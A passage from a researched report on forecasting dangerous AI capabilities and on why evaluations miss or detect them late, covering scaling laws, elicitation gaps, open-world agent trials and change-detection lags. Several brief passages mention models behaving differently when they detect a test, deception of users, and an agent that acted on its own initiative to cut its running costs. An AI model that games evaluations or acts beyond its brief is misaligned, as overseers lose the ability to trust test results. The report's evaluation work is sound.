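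Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance at multiplication and addition improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Multiple-choice scoring also hides progress, since a model gets no credit for raising its confidence in the right option from 10% to 40% if it still rates another option higher.

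Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. They found that models steadily improved at predicting the right answers to six BIG-Bench tasks while their scores stayed flat. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, and no one could use the hidden improvement to predict the model size at which scores would jump.

### Why a smooth measure may not give a warning

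Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published an article on the work of Schaeffer and colleagues that includes the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". That claim goes well beyond the evidence, because people can use a smooth measure as a warning only if they are already tracking it and know what value to look for.

Schaeffer and colleagues knew which tasks to examine because others had already seen models' performance jump on them. They also had the right answers, so they could count wrong tokens. A forecaster working before the jump would have had to pick the task, choose the measure and work out how accurate a model must be to be useful. A model that gets 99% of tokens right completes 74% of 30-token answers but only about 5% of 300-token answers, so the same per-token accuracy can make a model nearly ready for one job and almost useless for another.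 The calculation is also approximate, because errors in real answers are not independent. For an ability such as deceiving a user, nobody has a list of right answers to check tokens against.

Strict scoring is sometimes the right choice, because the result people care about may itself be all or nothing, as *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out. If an attack on a computer network needs 30 correct steps, an attacker who gets 27 right has probably not broken in. The jump from 4% to 74% would then be a real increase in danger, even though the underlying skill had improved smoothly.

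Some jumps also remain when researchers change the scoring method. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval, using the probability the model gave to the right option and the Brier score, which measures how far a set of probabilities is from the truth. Performance still improved sharply only after the model's general skill at predicting text passed a certain point. Snell and colleagues found the same on MMLU and a common-sense test.

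*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that luck also affects whether a capability appears. The experimenters trained models of the same design many times, changing only the random numbers used to start each run. On addition problems longer than those in training, the results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly, even on a continuous measure, the model's worst error on any token. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) suggests why. Models had to learn a particular pattern of looking back at earlier text before they could do certain tasks, such as copying a string. They learned it abruptly and at unpredictable times, though larger models did so earlier and more often. When the experimenters copied the learned pattern into an earlier version of the same model, the ability appeared sooner.

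If luck plays a large part in whether a training run produces an ability, average performance over many runs can rise smoothly with model size while performance in each run jumps. Suppose 20% of runs acquire an ability at one size and 50% at the next. The average gives a reasonable forecast of the odds, but a company that trains one enormous model can't use it to determine whether that model will have the ability. It is unclear how much this matters for frontier models, because most of the evidence comes from small ones. According to a 2026 survey of interpretability, Van der Wal and colleagues found that abilities usually emerge at similar stages in repeated runs, with some large exceptions.

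Schaeffer and colleagues were right that strict scoring produces many of the reported jumps. But a developer who relies on smooth progress still has to choose the right measure beforehand, and some abilities may not have one.

### Extrapolating from weaker models

Developers can already predict a language model's loss well. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. In the simplest form of a scaling law, loss is proportional to *C*^(−*b*), where *C* is the computing power used in training and *b* is a positive constant. Every doubling of computing power therefore reduces the loss by the same percentage. A company can train several small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. According to Wei and colleagues, such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

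Researchers can't tell from a forecast of loss whether a model will be able to write a working computer virus. To forecast abilities, they have to connect loss or computing power to scores on particular tasks, which is less reliable than forecasting loss alone. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed earlier data and found that, after a suitable transformation, scores closely followed a straight-line trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Forecasts of task scores have a better record under controlled conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy often followed a simple law as computing power increased.

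Researchers in 2026 still disagreed about how well a model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, indicates its capabilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance. If so, a small model trained for a long time could stand in for a larger one with the same loss. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with almost the same loss can perform very differently. Its method runs each model once over expert-written solutions and uses the results to rank the models on hard tasks, such as graduate science and olympiad programming. The ranking helps a developer decide which model to invest in, but it doesn't show when any model will pass a capability threshold.

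Outsiders can't usually train a series of models to make a forecast. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided the need by using models that already existed. They collected the benchmark scores of 77 public models and found that three underlying numbers accounted for about 97% of the differences between them. The first number, roughly a model's general ability, accounted for nearly 80% alone. The other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming. They then predicted success on a harder task with the formula

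*success rate* = *σ*(*a* + *b*₁*S*₁ + *b*₂*S*₂ + *b*₃*S*₃),

where *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the three numbers, *a* and the *b*s are constants fitted to the data, and *σ* is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The S-curve is flat at first and then steep, so with only five models to plot it can easily look like a jump.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones. It worked well on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, even when most of the weaker models did badly at them. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks as an agent when fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. The stronger models already existed, so the team could have unconsciously tuned the formula to fit them. But in May 2024 the team also published formulas for future models, and these still worked well when it checked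 them that September against 20 newly collected models, including the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

The method is particularly useful to governments because it needs only published scores. But it works only if someone has already written a test of the ability and at least a few models have begun to pass it.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a related method to forecast scores by date. They compared six methods on past data from 38 models. Then they used a model's release date to predict how people would rate it in head-to-head comparisons, and used that rating to predict its score as an agent. In February 2025 they forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by the start of 2026. They warned that this might be too low because they had not allowed for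 recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering. The forecast was somewhat too high, as Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about the best published result at the time.

### Fine-tuning a weaker model to reveal what is coming

These forecasts are much harder when every existing model still performs at chance, which is the case that matters most for an early warning. Snell and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on examples of a task needs less general skill to start succeeding at that task than a model that only receives a prompt. Fine-tuning on more examples lowers the required skill further.

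To make a forecast, they fine-tune weak models on different numbers of examples and record the loss at which success begins. They fit the curve

*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^*α* + *C*,

where *E* is that loss, *D* is the number of examples, and *k*, *α* and *C* are constants (this *C* is not computing power). Finally they extend the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which models should begin to succeed without fine-tuning, and the scaling law converts that loss into a size of training run.

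Snell and colleagues tested the method by using 3-billion-parameter versions of an open model to predict when versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters would start to succeed. They measured how much warning the method could give by leaving out more and more of the stronger small versions. The last column of this table gives the result as time, assuming that the computing power used to train the best models grows fourfold each year.

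| Test | Warning, as a multiple of training compute | Warning in time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | about 13 months |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 3.9 times | about 12 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | about 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1.9 times | about 6 months |

A government that took three months to accept the warning and five to respond would be ready for the first two abilities but a month or two late for the others. The actual warning would probably be shorter, because developers improve their methods as well as using more computing power. For comparison, Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power, but smaller models already showed those abilities.

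The test was also easier than a real forecast, because the researchers knew that larger models had already learned all four tasks. They then made a real forecast for a difficult programming test called APPS, predicting that models in Meta's Llama 2 series would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because the largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion.

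The method may also work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and it needs examples of people doing the task successfully. These examples are easy to find for school arithmetic, but a developer worried about biological weapons would have to assemble the material it wanted to keep away from the model.

Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the learning of an ability or reveals one that is already there. This matters less for timing than it might seem, because if a few hundred examples are enough to make a model do the task, anyone who can fine-tune that model already has access to the capability. The method then predicts when everyone else will be able to get it by typing a request. That warning is useful for a closed model whose developer controls fine-tuning, but with an open model, people who can fine-tune it already pose a danger.

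A separate method predicts how often a harmful answer will occur once a model has many users. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in 100,000 requests. A test with 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of finding nothing, while a million users making one request each would get about ten dangerous answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the survey that describes van der Wal's results, report a partial solution by Jones and colleagues, who estimate how likely a model is to give the harmful answer to each request in a small sample, then look at the highest probabilities. The highest probabilities rise predictably with the number of requests, so a developer can estimate the risk at up to a thousand times as many requests as it tested. The developer has to know in advance which harmful answer to look for.

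### Signs inside a training run

A developer might also get a warning by looking inside a model during training. According to Barez and colleagues, the internal structures that a model uses to recall facts form before it acquires the facts, and structures that track grammar form before its grammar improves. However, they consider nearly all of this evidence retrospective, because the researchers already knew that an ability had arrived when they searched earlier saved versions of the model for something that had changed first. Thousands of things change inside a model during training, so such a search will often find an apparent sign, even if that sign would not have worked as a warning.

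*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports predictions made in advance. Howe trained 30 small language models, identical except for their random starting points, on an artificial language. He was predicting when they would acquire induction, the ability to continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. If B followed A earlier, a model with this ability predicts B the next time A appears. Researchers already knew that models form a component that looks back at the previous token before they acquire induction, so Howe used this component as an early warning sign.

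The ability appeared a median of 975 training steps after the alarm, or about 15% of the training needed to reach it. Howe used 15 of the models to work out a 300-step range in which the ability should appear, and it appeared within that range in all 15 of the others. The model's loss gave only about 50 steps of warning. Howe then publicly committed to his rule before testing it further. It was right ten times out of ten on new models with a different design, and nine times out of ten on a different artificial language.

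An alarm that always rings would also have caught every case, so Howe tested for false alarms on 15 models that could not learn induction. Ten had training text with no repetition to learn from, and five were too shallow. The alarm stayed silent for all of them. He then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, and the alarm rang for all ten models that could not learn induction. He removed these false alarms by also requiring an early sign of the ability in the model's answers. On models that could learn induction, the combined alarm gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. A company that watched for a single internal sign could therefore be badly misled if it changed its training data.

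The 975-step gap did not stay fixed either. It more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step). Looking back over 80 runs, he found that the alarm went off after about 84% of the time the ability took to appear. He then tested this rule at another learning rate, and it held for all five models. If it also held for a frontier model that acquired an ability after 90 days of training, the alarm would go off on about day 76. A company could pause the run or tighten security in the remaining two weeks if it had decided beforehand what to do, but a government that needs five months to respond could not act in time.

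Howe states that the alarm's usefulness for frontier models has not been established. He studied one ability in very small models, working alone with a single graphics card. For most worrying abilities, nobody knows what internal structure to look for. Frontier companies also train one model at a time, so they have no set of similar runs, with and without the ability, on which to test an alarm. They would probably benefit most from copying his practice of building models that lack an ability and checking that the alarm does not go off.

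### How well people have forecast AI progress

People can combine trends with information that no formula includes, such as a rumour that a company is training a larger model. Their record of forecasting AI is mixed, and for years they mostly underestimated how fast it would progress.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sponsored a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted AI scores on four benchmarks. He published the first year's results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters underestimated progress on two of the benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected the best score to be 12.7% by June 2022, but it was 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. Their forecast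 for a video-recognition test was close. They were slightly too optimistic about the fourth benchmark, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them, expecting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

The Forecasting Research Institute found similar underestimates in its 2022 forecasting tournament. AI specialists gave an average estimate of 8.6% for the chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

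*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, erred in the opposite direction. It forecast that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best published scores that summer were about 75%. When the group graded its 2025 predictions early the next year, it found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the forecast pace, while most of the predicted events were roughly on schedule. At that pace, a development forecast for 12 months after publication would take about 18 months. Pimpale and colleagues had made a similar but smaller error on the same benchmark, so people who extrapolate steep trends can also expect too much.

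The error in a forecast depends on who made it and how, so a government can't correct every forecast by moving it a few years earlier. General panels have tended to predict progress too late, and the people who expected the fastest progress have sometimes predicted it too early. These errors also have different consequences. A school that used the forecasting contest on MATH to decide when to rethink its homework would have acted about three years late, while one that relied on *AI 2027* would have prepared some months early.

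Nobody can yet check forecasts of AGI against an outcome, but the forecasts have changed a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey held the year before. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. If forecasters used their evidence well, their revisions would be hard to predict, and about as many would be later as earlier. Repeated moves towards earlier dates suggest that forecasters had been too slow to learn from progress, or that new models kept surprising them. But rewording the same question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, so small revisions mean little.

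The RAND report concludes that the field has too few completed forecasts to show whose probabilities deserve trust. It advises governments to prepare for several plausible dates instead of one. It also recommends naming in advance the events that would make them revise their plans, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks without help. As with Karnofsky's tripwires, governments could agree on such a list without agreeing about dates, and a forecaster could try to predict when each event on it will happen. Those forecasts could be checked within a few years, so governments would learn which forecasters to believe while they still had decisions to make.

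## What tests miss in a model that already exists

People who forecast what the next model will do usually start from test results for current models, which often understate what those models can do. For example, GPT-3 scored at chance level on a test of word meanings. The writer Gwern reports that better prompting can raise that score above 70%, so the model had an ability that the first testers had not brought out.

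### What a failed test proves

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester didn't find a way to bring it out. As Gwern puts it, "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". *AI governance challenges part 1*, by the European think tank CFG, gives the example of a test for lying. A single lie in a hundred tests shows that a model can lie, but if it never lies, the tester knows only that it didn't lie in those hundred situations. A model that lies 1% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of telling no lies in a hundred tests.

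More tests would reduce that kind of error, but they don't help if the tester asks in the wrong way. GSM8K has more than a thousand test questions, so the 10.4% that Kojima and colleagues recorded with plain questions was a precise figure. But the same model scored about four times as high once they added a sentence to the prompt.

A score well below chance is a sign that something is wrong with the test. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions where guessing would score about 50%, the model scored 12.7% with one way of asking for its final answer and 54.3% with another. The first wording probably produced answers that the scoring method couldn't use, and neither score shows much skill at the questions.

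Testers sometimes test the wrong model. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of language models, looked for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong, but they tried them in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a modified version of GPT-3. According to Gwern, another researcher put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, which answered half of them correctly.

Gwern thinks critics should ask whether any prompt works, rather than whether a particular one does. Nobody can try every prompt, so someone who insisted on this standard could always deny that a model lacked an ability. In practice, testers have to stop at some point and report how hard they tried.

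Tests can also make a model look better than it is. Kapoor and colleagues point out that test questions often leak into training data, and that developers can train a model on any task defined precisely enough to be a benchmark. A model may therefore score highly on a test and still be unable to do the job the test is meant to represent.

### What an overlooked improvement is worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared the techniques people use to improve a model after its initial training. Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so they converted each improvement into the extra computing power a developer would have needed to get the same result by training a larger model. They call this the compute-equivalent gain:

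*gain* = *C′*/*C*

Here *C* is the computing power that went into the model, and *C′* is the amount needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique. For example, researchers fine-tuned a fairly small model, Toolformer, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain on those questions was more than 20.

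| Technique | Gain, in training compute | One-off cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | more than 9 times on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Teaching the model to use tools (Toolformer) | more than 20 times on some tests | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | about 10 times on a range of tests | about 2.5% | unchanged |
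| Picking the best of 100 answers | more than 26 times on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Running copies of the model as an agent | more than 10 times on a programming test | none | about 80 times |

Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in computing power would. If the computing power behind the best models grows fourfold each year, as in the earlier example, a fivefold gain equals about 14 months of growth and a twentyfold gain about 26 months. A tester who overlooks one of these techniques could underestimate a model by that much on the tasks the technique helps with.

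Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from published results rather than running their own experiments. Those results often allowed only a minimum estimate, and the researchers had little confidence in any single figure. The gains are also narrow. Training a model to follow instructions improved its performance on a test of following instructions as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in computing power would have, but it brought no improvement on many other language tests. Combining several techniques does not necessarily multiply their gains.

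Developers have since built some of these techniques into their models. Gwern writes in *NN Inner Monologue* that training on written-out reasoning had become standard by 2023, so a tester in 2026 who forgets to ask for it probably misses little. Tools, agent software and budgets now seem more likely sources of error, but the 2023 figures don't show how large those errors are.

### Where the shortfall comes from

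Prompts are the easiest thing to change. When Kojima and colleagues gave their model eight solved problems without the working, its score on MultiArith rose only to 33.8%. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step", with no examples, produced more than twice that score, and eight examples with the working written out produced 93.0%. A model like GPT-3 does a limited amount of computing before it produces each token, so it often can't finish a long calculation before it has to start answering. Writing down the steps lets it use its own text as working memory.

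No single prompt works best for every task. The same sentence lowered the model's score on a set of common-sense questions from 68.8% to 64.6%. Gwern reports that GPT-3 translated French better when the prompt simply labelled the two languages than when it included ten examples, apparently because the model treated the examples as a story to continue. A tester has to look for a good prompt for each task, and outside testers often don't have time to do that.

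Tools can make up for a model's weaknesses. A model that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator, and one with out-of-date knowledge can search the web. Davidson and colleagues also cite researchers who connected a model to robotic equipment for making chemicals. A developer can test a model with the tools available at the time, but users will keep connecting it to new ones.

Fine-tuning brings out abilities that prompts don't, and usually costs less than 1% as much as the original training, sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4, of which 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. Far more people can afford those sums than can afford to train a frontier model, so if others can fine-tune the model, many of them could bring out an ability that the developer missed.

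Fine-tuning can also harm a model's performance. AI Dungeon's developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on badly written adventure stories, and Gwern thinks this made it much worse. If a model fails a test after fine-tuning, testers can't assume that the original would have failed too.

Models also do better with more computing time for each answer. Google's PaLM scored 12.5% on GSM8K when it answered directly, 43.0% when it reasoned step by step, and 70.1% when it worked through each problem many times and gave its most common answer. Repeated attempts help even more when it is easy to tell which one worked. If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of independent attempts, a test that allows one attempt will nearly always record a failure, but a user who makes a hundred attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Someone breaking into a computer knows at once whether an attempt has succeeded,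 while checking a hundred sets of instructions for making a pathogen would be much harder.

Testers can rarely spend as much on a task as a determined user. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic in which it cost about $20,000 for agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Testing a model once on a benchmark with 200 tasks of that size would cost $4 million.

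Finally, tests miss abilities that nobody thought to test for. CFG compares testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. It cites Amodei's view that some of a model's abilities are discovered only after a million people have used it. ChatGPT had its first million users within five days. Many of their discoveries were harmless oddities, such as a nonsense phrase that ChatGPT treated as the word "distribute". But when customers are the first to discover an ability, the company learns of it after release, when some decisions are already hard to reverse.

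### Three abilities that people noticed late

The delay before anyone notices an ability has ranged from weeks to months, and some observers have taken much longer than others.

| Ability | When the model became public | When people noticed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems step by step | May 2020 (GPT-3) | July 2020 | Users of OpenAI's service and players of AI Dungeon |
| Writing code for web pages | May 2020 (GPT-3) | Summer 2020 | Sharif Shameem, a software developer |
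| Getting an app into Apple's App Store | February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | By May 2026 | Kapoor and colleagues |

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and let selected users try it the next month. OpenAI's paper on the model had reported that it was poor at multiplication. Gwern writes that in July, early users and AI Dungeon players found they could get it to solve such problems by inventing a dialogue in which a character worked through them step by step. He wrote this later, but he was using GPT-3 at the time, and a post by another early user supports his account.

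*You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* describes how that user led the model through adding up a list of numbers in AI Dungeon. The model explained the first step badly, recovered after more prompting, and eventually completed the sum when the user divided the work between two copies. The user "almost quit several times". A reader who typed in the opening question got a muddled answer, and the user replied that the reader might have given up too quickly. Another commenter pointed out the opposite risk, that people would share the examples in which the human's contribution was hardest to see.

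The reports about AI Dungeon therefore seem to be right, although its players share the credit with people using OpenAI's service directly. It is less clear whether they gave researchers the idea. Asking a model to show its working on a mathematics problem is an obvious thing to try, and people inside the laboratories may have thought of it independently.

Academics took far longer to recognise chain-of-thought reasoning than some hobbyists, who had needed only about two months. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, notes that the best-known paper on the technique came out 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and concludes that it may not be possible to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before release. Kojima and colleagues published their simpler version in May 2022, two years after OpenAI announced GPT-3. They used a later model in the same family, trained on data up to June 2021,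 so their scores don't show exactly how much of this ability the 2020 model had.

People noticed GPT-3's ability to write code sooner. OpenAI had trained it on text from the internet, and Shameem found that it could turn a description, such as five buttons with random colours and numbers, into working code for a web page. Gwern says the code often worked or needed only small repairs. Most programmers first learned of this ability from other people's demonstrations. OpenAI must have been at least partly aware of it, because the original home page for its service included an example of code completion. In 2021 the company released Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on code. OpenAI therefore took longer to turn the rough ability into a product than to notice it.

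The App Store trial is the most recent of the three cases, and the researchers were deliberately looking for the ability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Kapoor and colleagues published their results in May, so they recognised the ability within about three months. Their agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later, even though its sound switch did nothing.

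The delay in this case may have been longer than three months, because an earlier model might have managed the same task if anyone had asked it to. The agent also relied on OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer for days at a time, so the ability belonged to the model and OpenClaw together.

Three cases are too few to establish a typical delay. They also exclude abilities that no one has noticed yet, so the known delays are probably shorter than average.

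### How evaluators allow for what they miss

The App Store trial is what Kapoor and colleagues call an open-world evaluation. The agent gets a long, messy task, usually in the real world. People can help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers study the record of what it did instead of relying on a score.

Human help makes a large difference to the result. In an ordinary benchmark, an agent stopped by a CAPTCHA would fail. In the trial, people stepped in five times, four of them because of an Apple rule or a software crash. The researchers also did two practice runs, which exposed faults in their set-up. They told the agent that it was being evaluated and could ask for certain kinds of help, because otherwise it might have avoided asking and done worse than it could. Models may behave differently when they detect a test, but a success still shows that the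 model has the ability.

Reading the record showed that the agent had cut its own running cost, which a pass mark would have hidden. While waiting for Apple's decision, it found a cheaper way to check for news, without anyone asking it to, and reduced the cost from $35 an hour to $3. A tester who had multiplied the early hourly cost by the length of the job would have greatly overestimated what such agents cost to run.

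Open-world evaluations have serious limits. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers can't repeat them exactly, and that the results don't show which of two agents is better. Experts have to spend time judging the work, and they may overlook something important because the record of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. It can also be hard to tell how much of a success was due to human help. These evaluations are therefore better at finding an ability than at measuring how reliable it is, and a failure is still inconclusive.

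No other method has solved that last problem. More than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026, and the research agenda they produced says current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful ability. It describes ways to get closer to doing so, such as testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, giving the model tools, or making small changes to its weights. CFG reports that the British government's AI institute declines to call any system "safe" because it considers evaluations insufficient on their own.

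Karnofsky argued that an easy test can rule out a danger as long as models fail it. That is true only if the testers have brought out nearly everything the model can do. The history of GPT-3 suggests that they may not have, which weakens the case for relying on thresholds. Precautionary designations, which help when a test result is worrying but unclear, don't help when a model fails every test and nobody is worried.

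Davidson and colleagues suggest using a safety buffer that also allows for later improvements. On many tests, step-by-step prompting alone improved results more than a ninefold increase in training compute would have, so overlooking one prompt could have used up Anthropic's entire early sixfold buffer on those tasks. A buffer has to cover both the ability a model will gain while the developer prepares and the ability testers have already missed.

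The size of the second part depends on how hard the testers tried compared with the people who will use the model. If testers spend $100 on a task and a criminal group could spend $20,000, the developer learns very little from a failure. If testers spend more than any likely attacker could, use the best tools available and still fail, the developer has a reasonable basis for releasing the model. Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to report costs alongside results, which would let readers make this comparison. The developer would still have to repeat the test as tools improve and prices fall, because a task that costs $20,000 when the model comes out may cost far less a year later.

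## How long measurement takes to register a change

Even testers who bring out everything a model can do may be slow to notice that models have crossed a threshold or started improving faster. Each test gives only an estimate, and tests hard enough for the best models are expensive. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how regular testing can give early warning of a danger. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) uses simulated tests to measure how much later the warning comes when testers are short of money.

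### How a small budget delays detection

Bova starts from METR's data. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates a task's length to the model's chance of completing it. Bova assumes that future models will have curves of the same average steepness and that their time horizons will double every seven months, the trend METR reported in 2025. This gives him a hypothetical leading model for every three months from 2025 to 2030, and he knows exactly how able each one is.

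Bova then works out what it would cost to test them. In METR's data, when a task takes a person twice as long, a model's attempt costs about twice as much. He defines a full test as one with tasks ranging from those the current model completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. As models improve, the tasks have to get longer, so the cost of a full test doubles every seven months too. Testers whose budget doesn't grow as fast have to leave something out, and Bova assumes they drop the longest tasks first.

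If the tasks in a full test range in length from *s* to *l*, and the testers have a fraction *f* of the money they need, his cost formula simplifies to

*longest affordable task* = *f* × *l* + (1 − *f*) × *s*.

When *s* is much shorter than *l*, the tasks in the top doubling of length use about as much of the budget as all the shorter tasks together. Halving the budget therefore removes that doubling, which roughly halves the length of the longest task the budget can cover.

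Bova simulates each test many times. Each run draws tasks at random from the range the testers can afford, and the imaginary model passes or fails each task with the probability that its curve gives. He scores the results in two ways. The logistic estimate, which is METR's method, fits an S-curve to the passes and failures to find the model's 50% time horizon. The weighted score adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, with more weight on the harder levels. It represents the usual practice of reporting the share of a benchmark that a model has solved. Both alarms are set to go off when a model reaches a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, which is about 291 hours, or more than seven 40-hour weeks of work.

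With the logistic estimate, the chance of an alarm rose steeply at the threshold even when Bova cut the budget heavily. The weighted score worked well only with close to a full budget. With smaller budgets the alarm came late, and in a growing share of runs it never came. Bova reports the lag as the median delay among runs in which the alarm went off, so it excludes the runs with no alarm.

A simplified example shows why the two methods differ. Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks at five lengths, each double the one before, with weights from 1 for the shortest to 5 for the longest. From shortest to longest, a model at the threshold passes 90%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of the tasks. Its weighted score is 5.4, so the testers set the alarm there.

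| Share of the full budget | Longest tasks kept | Score of a model at the threshold | Highest possible score | Delay before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,165 hours | 5.4 | 15 | none |
| 48% | 583 hours | 4.9 | 10 | about 2 months |
| 23% | 291 hours | 3.9 | 6 | about 11 months |
| 10% | 146 hours | 2.4 | 3 | no alarm, ever |

In the last row, even a perfect model scores only 3, but the logistic estimate still works. If a model passes 90% of 73-hour tasks and 75% of 146-hour tasks, its logistic curve falls to 50% at 291 hours, so testers can locate that point without running any tasks that long.

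The extrapolation works so well because the models in Bova's simulation follow the same kind of curve that the estimate fits. Real models are less regular, and he found that the steepness of their curves varied a lot. METR (2026) reported in March that its curve was very sensitive to how models did on very easy tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raised its estimates of their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Bova's result is a good reason to record how hard each task is, which takes little effort, but a weaker one to think that testers can do without the long tasks.

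Testers do face the kind of budget limit he describes. In one example from The Decoder, a simulated cyber attack takes a human expert about 20 hours, and no model tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain far more from extra computing time than older ones, so a test with a fixed limit underestimates the newest models most and makes progress look slower than it is. AISI found that such limits could hide substantial gains in fields from cybersecurity to healthcare. Release schedules also leave less time to run tests that keep getting longer. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that directs computing power to the tasks where the result is still uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise enough. This helps testers get more from a fixed budget, but it can't help with a task that needs more than the whole budget.

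### The price of avoiding false alarms

Testers who combine results from many months have to decide how much evidence is enough to raise an alarm. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. E. S. Page proposed a method for it in 1954, for use in factory inspection, and in 1971 Gary Lorden proved that no method can do much better when false alarms have to be rare.

The method keeps a running total. Each month the tester works out how much more likely the latest result would be if progress had sped up than if it hadn't, and adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to the total. If the total falls below zero, the tester resets it to zero. When it passes a fixed limit, the tester raises the alarm. A high limit prevents most false alarms but takes longer to reach after a real change. Roughly,

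*delay* ≈ ln(*T*) / *I*,

where *T* is the average number of months between false alarms and *I* is the average amount that each month's result adds to the total once progress really has sped up. If *I* is 0.5, a typical month raises the odds of a speed-up by a factor of about 1.65.

| Average time between false alarms | Delay if *I* = 0.25 | *I* = 0.5 | *I* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.9 months | 5.0 months | 2.5 months |
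| 10 years | 19.1 months | 9.6 months | 4.8 months |
| 100 years | 28.4 months | 14.2 months | 7.1 months |

This table is illustrative, and its values of *I* are assumptions. At 0.5 units a month, a government that tolerates one false alarm a decade waits about 9.6 months for a true alarm, while one that tolerates a false alarm every year waits about five. In the first section's example, a rule that worked up to a horizon of 100 hours had a window of a little over ten months, and the government needed five months to respond. The government would be just in time if it accepted one false alarm a year, and about four months late if it accepted one a decade.

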